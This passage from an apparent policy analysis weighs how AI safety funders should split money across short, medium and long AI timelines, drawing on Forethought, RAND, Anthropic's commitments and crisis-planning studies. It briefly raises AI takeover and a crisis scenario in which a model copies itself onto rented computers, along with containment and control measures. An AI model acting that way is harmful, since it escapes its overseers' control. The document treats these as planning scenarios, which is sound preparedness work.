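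These shares of importance are the right shares of money only if each timeline needs its own separate work and each doubling of the money spent on a timeline adds the same amount of good. If gains grew with the square root of spending instead, the foundation should divide its money in proportion to the squares of the importance figures, which gives about 53%, 42% and 6%. If gains were proportional to spending, it should put everything into the short timeline, or everything into the medium one if the first leverage figure is halved. The shares also apply to the whole field's money, not to one funder's.

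### The case for weighting short timelines

If transformative AI arrives soon, governments will have done little to prepare and few people will be working on the problem, so each will matter more. They will also know which companies lead, how those companies train their models and who holds political office. The danger is probably greater too, because researchers will have had less time to learn how to make AI safe.

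*Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog Multiplier, puts numbers on this case. It focuses on when people will make the decisions that matter most, which may be well before or after AI reaches any particular milestone. It borrows rough figures from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then sets leverage at 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one-third after that. Multiplying each share by its leverage and rescaling the total to 100% gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

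He uses them to judge a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that would make someone 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. Without the leverage figures, the degree is slightly better than starting work immediately, by 63 to 60 (1.4 × 45 against 15 + 25 + 20). With them, it is much worse, by 61 to 87. He says his leverage figures could be totally wrong, since he adapted them from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But the degree stops being worthwhile once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times its level in the following years, so his conclusion would hold even if the figures were far off.

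The most dangerous timeline isn't always the one where safety work can help most. Delaney observes that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% on the foundation's short timeline, 5% on the medium one and 2% on the long one, the total risk would be 8.6%, and 70% of it would come from the short timeline. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may instead see a short timeline as nearly hopeless and prefer to work on the longer ones, where humanity has a better chance.

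Both arguments fit an S-shaped curve linking preparation to the chance of success, Q. On the usual version, the logistic curve, a little more preparation raises Q in proportion to Q(1 − Q), which is 0.25 when Q is 50% and about 0.05 when Q is 5% or 95%. The same work therefore does about five times as much good when success is as likely as not as when it is nearly certain or nearly hopeless. A funder who favours short timelines because they are dangerous also has to believe that they aren't nearly hopeless.

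### How good is the future that safety work protects?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a January research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that the case for short timelines leaves something out. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. The note separates two ways of doing good:

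- preventing takeover: reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover
- improving the future: increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If automation comes early, they expect AI to improve more abruptly afterwards, which could let one company or government seize extreme power. A later date would give institutions more warning and more help from AI they can trust. But it would also make China more likely to lead, and both put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains decisive dominance. A later date also means more years in which AI could help someone start a pandemic, or rivalry over AI could lead to war.

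To compare the futures, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the value lies in outcomes close to the best possible. Reaching such an outcome requires four conditions. Each author estimated the chance of meeting each condition, assuming the earlier ones were met and AI had not taken over. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
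| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough power for people with good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| No serious failure to reflect on values or reconcile them | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four (product) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

Taylor and MacAskill both find the 2035 future the most valuable. It is worth about 30% more than the 2027 future on Taylor's figures and about 50% more on MacAskill's. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. The note also values the 2035 future 55% to 90% above the 2045 one. The 90% figure seems to be a mistake, because it uses 0.14 as the product of Taylor's four estimates for 2045. They multiply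 to 0.16, which makes her gap about 75%.

This adjustment is large enough to move the medium timeline ahead of the short one in the foundation's priorities. If the foundation's leverage figures of 3, 2 and 1 measured only how much takeover risk a dollar removes, multiplying them by the value of the future would give the short, medium and long timelines 41%, 48% and 10% of the importance on Taylor's estimates, and 37%, 51% and 12% on MacAskill's.

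MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today should focus on a short timeline rather than 2035, because they may well be able to reduce risk by more than the extra 30–50% on the short one. Funders are in a different position, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two. On a longer timeline, their money can grow and organisations have time to expand. The note reports that the resources of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work, have grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, they would grow to between two and six times their 2027 size by 2035. Funders might also be able to hire AI researchers in huge numbers later. But governments and other donors would probably be spending more by then, so each funder's contribution would matter less.

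For work that improves a future without takeover, such as preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI, they favour timelines of ten years or more. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover on those timelines, so the improvement is less likely to be wasted. They aren't sure whether the improvement would also be easier to achieve.

The authors call the note rough and several of its estimates "illegible guesses". They began by expecting longer timelines to lead to better futures, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the short timeline first. They discussed the arguments with each other, so their agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. The estimates also depend on an unusual standard of value. A funder who mainly wants to keep people alive might consider all futures without takeover about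 equally good, and would then have no reason to make the adjustment.

### Planning for the whole range

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole distribution of possible arrival dates, so that they are protected against an early arrival and can still use the opportunities of a late one. He supports hedging by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little of this. But he suspects that some people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early arrival, though he admits that nobody has a clear view of the field's whole portfolio.

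Ord's example of slow work is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still stay with it about half the time.

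But the loss can be much larger than 20%. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and effort has three times as much leverage in that case, then that case accounts for 43% of the importance (0.6 out of 1.4). Ord acknowledges that early work is more valuable because so few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The loss also depends on the forecast. The Kokotajlo distribution that Ord uses has a median of 2030, so a project that took until 2031 would more likely than not be too late.

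Even so, a slow project can be worth the risk if it is good enough. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's view that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, which matters little if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work pointless, and he considers it a mistake to plan around minimising regret. He is talking about regret as a feeling, though, and a funder can still use minimax regret to limit the size of its losses.

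Ord proposes that people specialise within a shared portfolio. Governments and the safety community should make sure somebody prepares for each plausible timeline, but no individual has to prepare for them all. An official who can influence a law this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up. Delaney similarly wants staff at leading AI companies to focus on very short timelines and secondary school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

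This works only if someone checks the overall split between short and long timelines. If every specialist separately decides that short timelines offer the most leverage, nobody will be left to prepare for 2045.

Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived, though he admits this rule is very simplistic. He thinks the arguments for prioritizing short timelines are slightly stronger overall, partly because it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the 30th percentile falls early in 2029, shortly after the current presidential term. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts for AGI, it falls between 2039 and 2050. The rule moves planning dates earlier but doesn't narrow the disagreement between forecasters.

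### Work for one timeline and work for several

Many kinds of work have a natural timeline. These examples come mostly from MacAskill and Taylor, and Delaney.

| Work | Pays mainly on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques | Short | There will be no time to develop better ones |
| Policy work inside AI companies | Short | Staff can change a company's decisions quickly |
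| US government policy | All | The US government is likely to matter whenever AI arrives |
| Support for candidates for junior political office | Medium and long | They need years to reach powerful positions |
| Outreach to school and university students | Medium and long | The students have to finish their training first |
| Building an AI safety field in China | Medium and long | It takes time, and China is likelier to lead later |

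A funder who is unsure about timelines might look first for work in the "all" category, which is broader than the table suggests. In the Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor point out that research aimed at a short timeline also builds a team, which can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Long-timeline work is harder to adapt. If AI arrives in 2028, a student due to graduate in 2031 can't help. But some of that work has to start now, because funding in 2035 can't immediately give people ten years of experience.

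Slow research might still be worthwhile on a short timeline if AI does most of it. According to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, people could start an ambitious line of research now and leave AI agents to finish it within a few years. That requires the people who direct the agents to choose the project, so even a scientifically strong proposal would have little value on a short timeline if nobody at the AI companies took it seriously. Researchers who want their work continued this way should therefore spend more time winning the respect of those companies' leaders and agreeing on how the work would help.

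### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how quickly to spend its money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all philanthropic money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how companies and governments develop AI, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A computer then searches for the spending plan that makes that chance highest, averaged over AGI's possible arrival dates.

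The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

All of these rates are above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer believed funders were spending at the time. A harder safety problem raises the best spending rate if AGI is near and lowers it if AGI is far away. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve. When safety is hard, early spending achieves little by itself, so a funder with plenty of time does better to let its capital grow until it can spend enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

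The benefit of the best plan varies as much as the rates. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, it improves the chance of success by about 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random instead of fixing them, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. When he let the rate change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. He warned that these results came from few samples.

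The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. He guessed that influence loses half its value in less than three years, as companies rise and fall, while research loses about 3% a year. At those rates, influence bought in 2027 would keep about 14% of its value by 2035, and research would keep 79%. The value of research spending therefore depends much less on timelines, although research tied closely to today's language models might lose value faster.

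In the model, the funder can't delay AGI and the returns to spending never change. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer consider this omission its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If others will solve the problem anyway, the funder's plan hardly matters. The omission has probably become more serious since 2022, because AI companies and government institutes now have substantial safety teams.

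The financial inputs are out of date too. Cook started from $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement and assigned $4 billion of it to AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. The rise of AI companies has since created new donors, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to give away a quarter of the model's starting fund in 2026. Cook also cited a forecast with a median of 2040 for AGI, while Lifland's group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. For anyone who accepts the group's forecast, the relevant column is 2030, where the best rates are 25–35% a year.

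It is hard to tell whether funders have caught up, because the size of the total fund is uncertain. The six largest funders expect to give about $1.75 billion in 2026, which would be 30% of a $5.8 billion fund but only 12% of a $14.6 billion one. The fund's size depends partly on how much of their new wealth AI company founders, staff and investors eventually give away.

In most of the cases Cook and Corlouer tried, a funder who expected AGI soon gained nothing by saving for the chance that it would come late. They also found that a funder who expected AGI around 2050 should still spend quickly when research was a poor substitute for influence and influence was either fading fast or becoming much more expensive. Access to today's leading companies may be influence of this kind. MacAskill and Taylor note that many people in AI safety work at or with these companies. The two expect that influence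 to shrink as the field becomes more crowded, governments take more control or the lead passes to China.

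## When is it better to wait, start small or commit in advance?

A funder deciding whether to pay for a whole project now or save the money can often pay for a small first stage instead, then fund the rest only if the project turns out to be useful. The benefit is option value, which is what a funder gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the foundation is considering equipment for verifying an international agreement on AI. The equipment costs 10 units to develop. It is worth 30 if an agreement comes and nothing otherwise, and the foundation puts the chance of an agreement at 20%. If it commits the full amount now, it loses 4 units on average:

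0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4.

It could instead spend 2 on a pilot and finish the work for another 10 once an agreement is in sight. Let r be the chance that, if an agreement is coming, the sign appears early enough to finish in time. The foundation then gains 30 − 10 = 20, so the plan is worth

0.2 × r × 20 − 2 = 4r − 2.

The pilot is worthwhile only if r is above one half. It raises the cost of the finished equipment from 10 to 12, but at r = 0.8 it is still worth 1.2 because the foundation usually saves 8 when there is no agreement.

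Waiting without a pilot might be better still. If engineers who start from nothing when the sign appears have a chance q of finishing in time, waiting is worth 4q. The pilot is therefore better only if it raises that chance by more than 50 percentage points. If it raises the chance from 10% to 80%, the pilot is worth 1.2 and waiting is worth 0.4. If the chance without a pilot is 40% instead, waiting is worth 1.6, which is more than the pilot's 1.2.

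The best choice also depends on how likely an agreement is. Suppose r is 0.8 and the foundation can't finish the work later if it spends nothing now. It should then spend nothing if the chance of an agreement is below 12.5%, run the pilot if it is between 12.5% and about 57%, and commit the full amount above that. Two advisers who put the chance at 15% and 50% can therefore both support the pilot.

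The sign may also appear when no agreement is coming, in which case the foundation wastes 10. If f is the chance of the sign appearing when no agreement is coming, the value of the plan falls to 4r − 8f − 2. These invented figures compare three signs that the foundation could wait for.

| Sign that releases the money | Comes in time (r) | False alarm (f) | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments announce talks | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
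| Negotiators publish a draft that includes inspections | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Governments sign | 0.3 | 0 | −0.8 |

The earliest sign wastes too much money on talks that fail, and the most reliable one usually comes too late.

### Signposts, triggers and prepared responses

Water planners face similar choices, because the sea may rise slowly or quickly and a dike takes years to build. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier planning methods into one for such cases. With this method, planners take a first step, choose what to watch, and decide in advance how they will respond.

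A signpost is a fact planners track to see whether the plan is still on course, and a trigger is the value of a signpost at which they act. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, a corrective action adjusts it, and a capitalising action takes advantage of an opportunity. The fourth response is to reassess the whole plan, which planners do if its assumptions have clearly failed.

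They also estimate each action's "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting the plan's objectives. The date differs between scenarios, and a rough estimate is enough, such as "in about 50 years, and no sooner than 40".

The team tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years and that improvements could add roughly ten more. After that, the government might want to store more water by raising the level of the lake. It would have ruled out that option if it had already chosen to protect the area from floods by keeping the lake at its present level and installing much larger pumps. Planners therefore need to map which later choices each early choice would rule out.

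Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions, so the case only illustrates the method. They also cite an older warning that following one plan over time can't prove a planning method works, because nobody sees how a different plan would have done.

### A plan for the foundation

The foundation could build this kind of plan around its pilot. It would first spend 2 on a prototype, keep 10 in reserve, and arrange for a manufacturer and two data centres to be available later. The rest of the plan might look like this.

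| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| International negotiations | A published draft includes inspections | Release the 10 and finish the equipment | Capitalising |
| Access for testing | The first data centre withdraws | Move the tests to the second | Defensive |
| Pace of AI progress | Two independent estimates find that it has doubled | Switch to a simpler design that takes less time | Corrective |
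| Where developers train the best models | A leading model comes from many small sites that inspectors would miss | Ask whether the equipment can work at all | Reassessment |
| Time | No draft by the end of 2030 | Publish the designs and reconsider the reserve | Reassessment |

METR's estimate for Anthropic might count as the first of the two estimates needed in the third row. The last row stops the foundation from continuing the project out of habit.

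Someone also has to watch each signpost and have the authority to act. If finishing the equipment takes 18 months and the foundation's board meets only twice a year, the total delay could be two years. The board could easily shorten it by authorising the director in advance to release the money when the draft appears.

### Have triggers worked for AI?

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans. For example, planners who assume long timelines should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy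 dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

That history is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it looks, because governments had generally not promised to do anything when an AI passed a professional examination. The milestones show that surprising results don't change policy by themselves, but they provide little evidence about what happens when somebody has prepared a response.

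AI companies provide a better test. Many have made if-then commitments, which are promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced early warnings, or said they couldn't rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own commitments after two and a half years and reported several successes. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the commitment pushed it to develop better classifiers, the programs among these safeguards that detect and block dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first one.

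The thresholds themselves worked less well. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

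Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but this happened only to a limited extent. It had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined, and it now thinks some of them might be impossible for a single company to implement. It has withdrawn an earlier promise to pause, and its revised policy relies more on public goals.

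This is a company's account of its own conduct, but it suggests when triggers are likely to work. Anthropic carried out the response that it had defined in detail, could afford and could complete alone. It also acted without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold. The foundation's trigger for releasing its own money meets similar conditions, but a trigger that depends on several governments acting together does not.

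### Telling others what you will do

Mengesha's criticism of company safety policies is mainly about this need to act together. He credits the companies with naming who decides, specifying what evidence those people need, and promising to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But each company handles each type of hazard separately, and some cases have no clear trigger, including a cyberattack that spreads into a biology laboratory and disables its safety procedures, and psychological harm that builds up gradually among vulnerable users. In a crisis like that, companies, cloud providers and officials might be discussing their responses for the first time.

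Mengesha supports his argument with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players could avoid a shared catastrophe only if they contributed enough between them. When they didn't know where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed because each player doubted that the others would do enough, even though the players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Companies that disagree about when AI becomes dangerous have the same reason to withhold contributions.

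His proposed registry of response plans is meant to reduce that doubt. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. All participants would file their plans in a standard format, so the authority could look for gaps and conflicts. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented computers, the developer might be relying on the cloud provider to shut them down, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. The registry could expose that gap before the emergency. The authority could keep sensitive plans confidential. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance at government contracts.

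Mengesha admits that organisations might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, that everyone might mistake filing plans for being prepared, and that companies or agencies might influence which scenarios the panel chooses. The bonds he suggests would work only if outsiders could tell whether a trigger had occurred, which Anthropic couldn't determine for its own models' biological abilities.

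The registry doesn't have to make responses automatic, so it conflicts less with RAND's warning than it first appears to. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination considerably, even without any legal commitment. A cloud provider that knows what a developer intends to do can prepare for it, even though the developer might later change its mind. Mengesha would start with a few scenarios, some willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the participants' plans.

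### When the sign fails or comes too late

A measure can reach its ceiling before AI reaches the threshold. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a new test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, while human experts scored about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many later models have scored in the high 80s, so close together that the test barely distinguishes them. RAND's own trigger, a software project lasting several weeks, has a similar weakness. If the longest task in a test takes a person two days, a model that can work alone for a month gets the same top score as one that can only manage two-day tasks.

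Sarma and colleagues therefore want evaluators to refresh tests with new questions every month, keep some questions secret and combine several imperfect indicators. A funder can also start a review once the best models get nearly everything right, because the test can then no longer show that they are below the threshold. Anthropic took a similar approach to biological risk. The drawback is more false alarms, which Mengesha says damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards.

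Rapid progress can also leave too little time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of a certain length, and the length it can manage doubles every d months. If a response takes L months, it has to begin when AI reaches

2^(−L/d)

of the dangerous level. With a response time of 12 months and a doubling time of four, the trigger belongs at one-eighth of that level. If doubling then speeds up to every two months, AI goes from the trigger to the danger in six months, and the response is only half finished. A safe trigger would have been at one sixty-fourth, a level that AI may already have passed. In that case there is nothing left to wait for, and the funder has to decide whether to commit now.

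The best remedy is to respond faster. If preparation cuts the response time from 12 months to four, a trigger at one-quarter of the dangerous level is early enough even when capability doubles every two months. Faster monitoring helps too, because the time it takes to notice a change is part of the delay. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign, but companies can track it much better than outsiders, and each may be reluctant to disclose it first. If an ability appears suddenly, without passing through weaker versions that could set off a trigger, only safeguards already in place would work.

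Some preparations take so long that they have to start before there are signs they're needed. Sarma and colleagues suggest adjusting support for workers as job losses appear, but point out that governments need years to build up retraining programmes, expand unemployment insurance and make benefits portable between jobs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point about legal, institutional and physical safeguards against the misuse of extremely advanced AI.

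A small pilot study suggests that the problem is common. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model or mobilising its own agencies. They rated 13 of these against a range of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not act in time without preparing first. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so being unable to do one of them could make the whole response fail. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two for each item, and put little weight on the results.

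Preparing early also risks preparing for the wrong thing. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't anticipate a virus like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. They recommend prioritising abilities that are useful in many scenarios. In their pilot, mobilising government agencies and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use ranked first.

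An adaptive plan can start slow preparations immediately and leave only the quick, expensive part until later. For example, a parliament could pass a law now that raises unemployment benefits only if unemployment goes above a certain rate. The slow legislative work would then be finished before anyone needed the higher benefits.

Staging works only if the slow part is cheap. Suppose the foundation's staged project still costs 12 in total and r is still 0.8, but the slow part costs more than the original pilot's 2. At a 20% chance of an agreement, staging stops being worthwhile once the slow part costs more than about 3.4. If it costs 6, the foundation loses 1.2 on average even if the sign always comes in time. The foundation then has to rely on its forecast. It should keep its money if the chance of an agreement is 20% and commit the full 10 now if the chance is 60%.

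## Which safety investments have held up when assumptions changed?

Some preparations have to start before anyone knows which future they are for, so funders look for investments that would be useful in all of them. Several groups have suggested candidates, based mostly on judgement. But a few of the assumptions behind earlier safety investments have already changed, so we can check how useful those investments were afterwards.

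### What should pay in every future?

Sarma and colleagues name four government investments that they think are worthwhile in every future: deep technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track changes in AI capability, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to keep their value whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology, because none of them depends on one technical design. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as imposing strict safety requirements soon if transformative AI will arrive early, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it will arrive late.

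The case for preparing early is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise the rules. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for evaluators and monitoring that would have been useful anyway.

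The case against is that the second mistake does more harm than it seems to. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed early rules can favour large companies over new ones, hold back open-source developers and obstruct defensive uses of AI, and nobody can measure the research they prevent. The comparison can also justify almost any spending. If a preparation costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.1%. If the imagined loss is a million, that threshold falls to 0.0001%. To know when to stop, a government has to estimate how much harm the next unit of spending would prevent.

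Sarma and colleagues built their list by favouring actions that do reasonably well in many futures, but they didn't test it against any computed futures. Language models did the primary drafting of their report, and human researchers reviewed it. RAND also does some of the evaluation work that Sarma and colleagues want funders to expand. These are reasons to compare the list with what has happened, though they don't make it wrong. Evaluation can also cause harm, as it did when a test led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

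Sarma and colleagues also qualify the report's claim about "every" future. They concede that many of the preparations would not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. For example, an institute that needs four years to hire and train its staff would be of little use if human-level AI arrived in two. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize whatever they can do quickly.

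Mengesha and colleagues, who rated what governments might need to do in an AI crisis, propose that governments prioritize abilities that are valuable across many possible futures or that protect against the most severe ones at low cost. These two criteria can lead to different investments. In their pilot, coordination within and between governments did best on the first. For the second, the researchers looked for abilities that only the existential scenarios required, and found a single family, the ability to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

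Whether something looks useful in many futures depends on which futures are considered. Mengesha and colleagues cite 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s. Twelve involved terrorism, so the abilities that looked widely useful were mostly useful against terrorists. To avoid this, the researchers built their own scenarios from fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval, and tried to cover every combination. Each scenario could occur in at least two of the British government's five worlds, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so the pilot is a better guide to crises in a fast world than in a slow one.

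### Resilience as insurance

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. He expects AI accidents to become normal because agents act quickly inside systems whose parts are tightly connected. He wants companies to limit how many actions an agent can take in an hour, utilities to keep manual controls that work without AI, and local officials to find out before an emergency whether they have the power to disconnect a data centre. Many such measures would also help against ordinary criminals or natural disease, and most work even if no one knows whether a person or an AI caused the harm.

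Jackson claims that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still come out ahead by suffering less from accidents. He illustrates this with a runner-up whose losses from AI incidents are 5% lower than the winner's. Whether the runner-up comes out ahead depends heavily on how large those losses are. The table applies invented losses to Jackson's four scenarios. It assumes that AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year once it has the technology, that the runner-up gets it five years after the winner, and that each country suffers only from its own AI.

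| Scenario | Winner's yearly losses | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| Small net benefit | 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
| Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 | From the start |
| Significant net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start |

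The runner-up overtakes the winner within a useful time only if accidents cancel most of the benefits. Jackson likewise calls resilience less critical in the favourable scenarios. The figures also leave out what resilience costs. Resilience saves 1 unit a year in the first scenario, about 5 in the middle two and 10 in the last, so a programme that cost 2 units a year would lose money in the first scenario and pay for itself in the others. Like insurance, it can be well worth buying even though it doesn't pay off in every future. Jackson leaves aside the extremes of human extinction and radical abundance, though he doesn't dismiss them.

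### What two opposed camps agree on

If people with opposite expectations support the same measure, its value probably doesn't depend on what they disagree about. In 2025, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote an essay with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The three forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can do were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

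Even so, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists many measures that both sides support. They want to fund alignment research, develop controls that work even if alignment fails, and keep AI from running critical systems on its own. They also want independent audits during and after training, mandatory transparency about safety measures, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Both think governments should have enough expertise to follow the industry and should watch for a company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

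People can agree that a safety measure is good and still disagree about how much to spend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects. The three forecasters expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they have reason to put far more money into alignment.

Everyone in both camps also assumed that the world would still look much the same in early 2029 and that AI this capable would probably not arrive before then. Lifland's group now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the *AI 2027* camp had said that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI automated AI research. The chip controls in the group's Plan A go far beyond anything on the shared list. The forecasters may still support everything they signed in 2025, but they no longer seem to think those measures would be enough.

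### Legal thresholds based on training

Four cases show what happened to safety investments after an important assumption changed. They are a selection, not a controlled test. Each attracted attention because something went wrong, and investments that kept working are easier to miss. We also cannot observe what would have happened without the investments.

To identify the most powerful AI models before anyone had tested them, policymakers used the number of operations performed in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Both rules were based on the assumption that the most capable models would be those trained with the most operations.

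*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out practical advantages of using computation as a threshold. Computation is an objective quantity, regulators can act on it early, and tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a compromise between what regulators want to catch and what they can measure. Most risks rise gradually, so any threshold will misclassify some models.

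Developers then found more ways to improve a model after training, such as letting it reason for longer, having it try many answers to the same question, or turning it into an agent with tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. A model that does more work on each question might reach the same ability with 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The paper compares the EU's rules, the American order and Britain's emerging code, and finds that none of them bases any duty on the computation used when a model is run.

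Developers also have older ways to stay under a threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), apparently an earlier paper by Ansari, fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. Training methods also become more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model trained two years from now with a ninth of the threshold amount could match one trained exactly at the threshold today.

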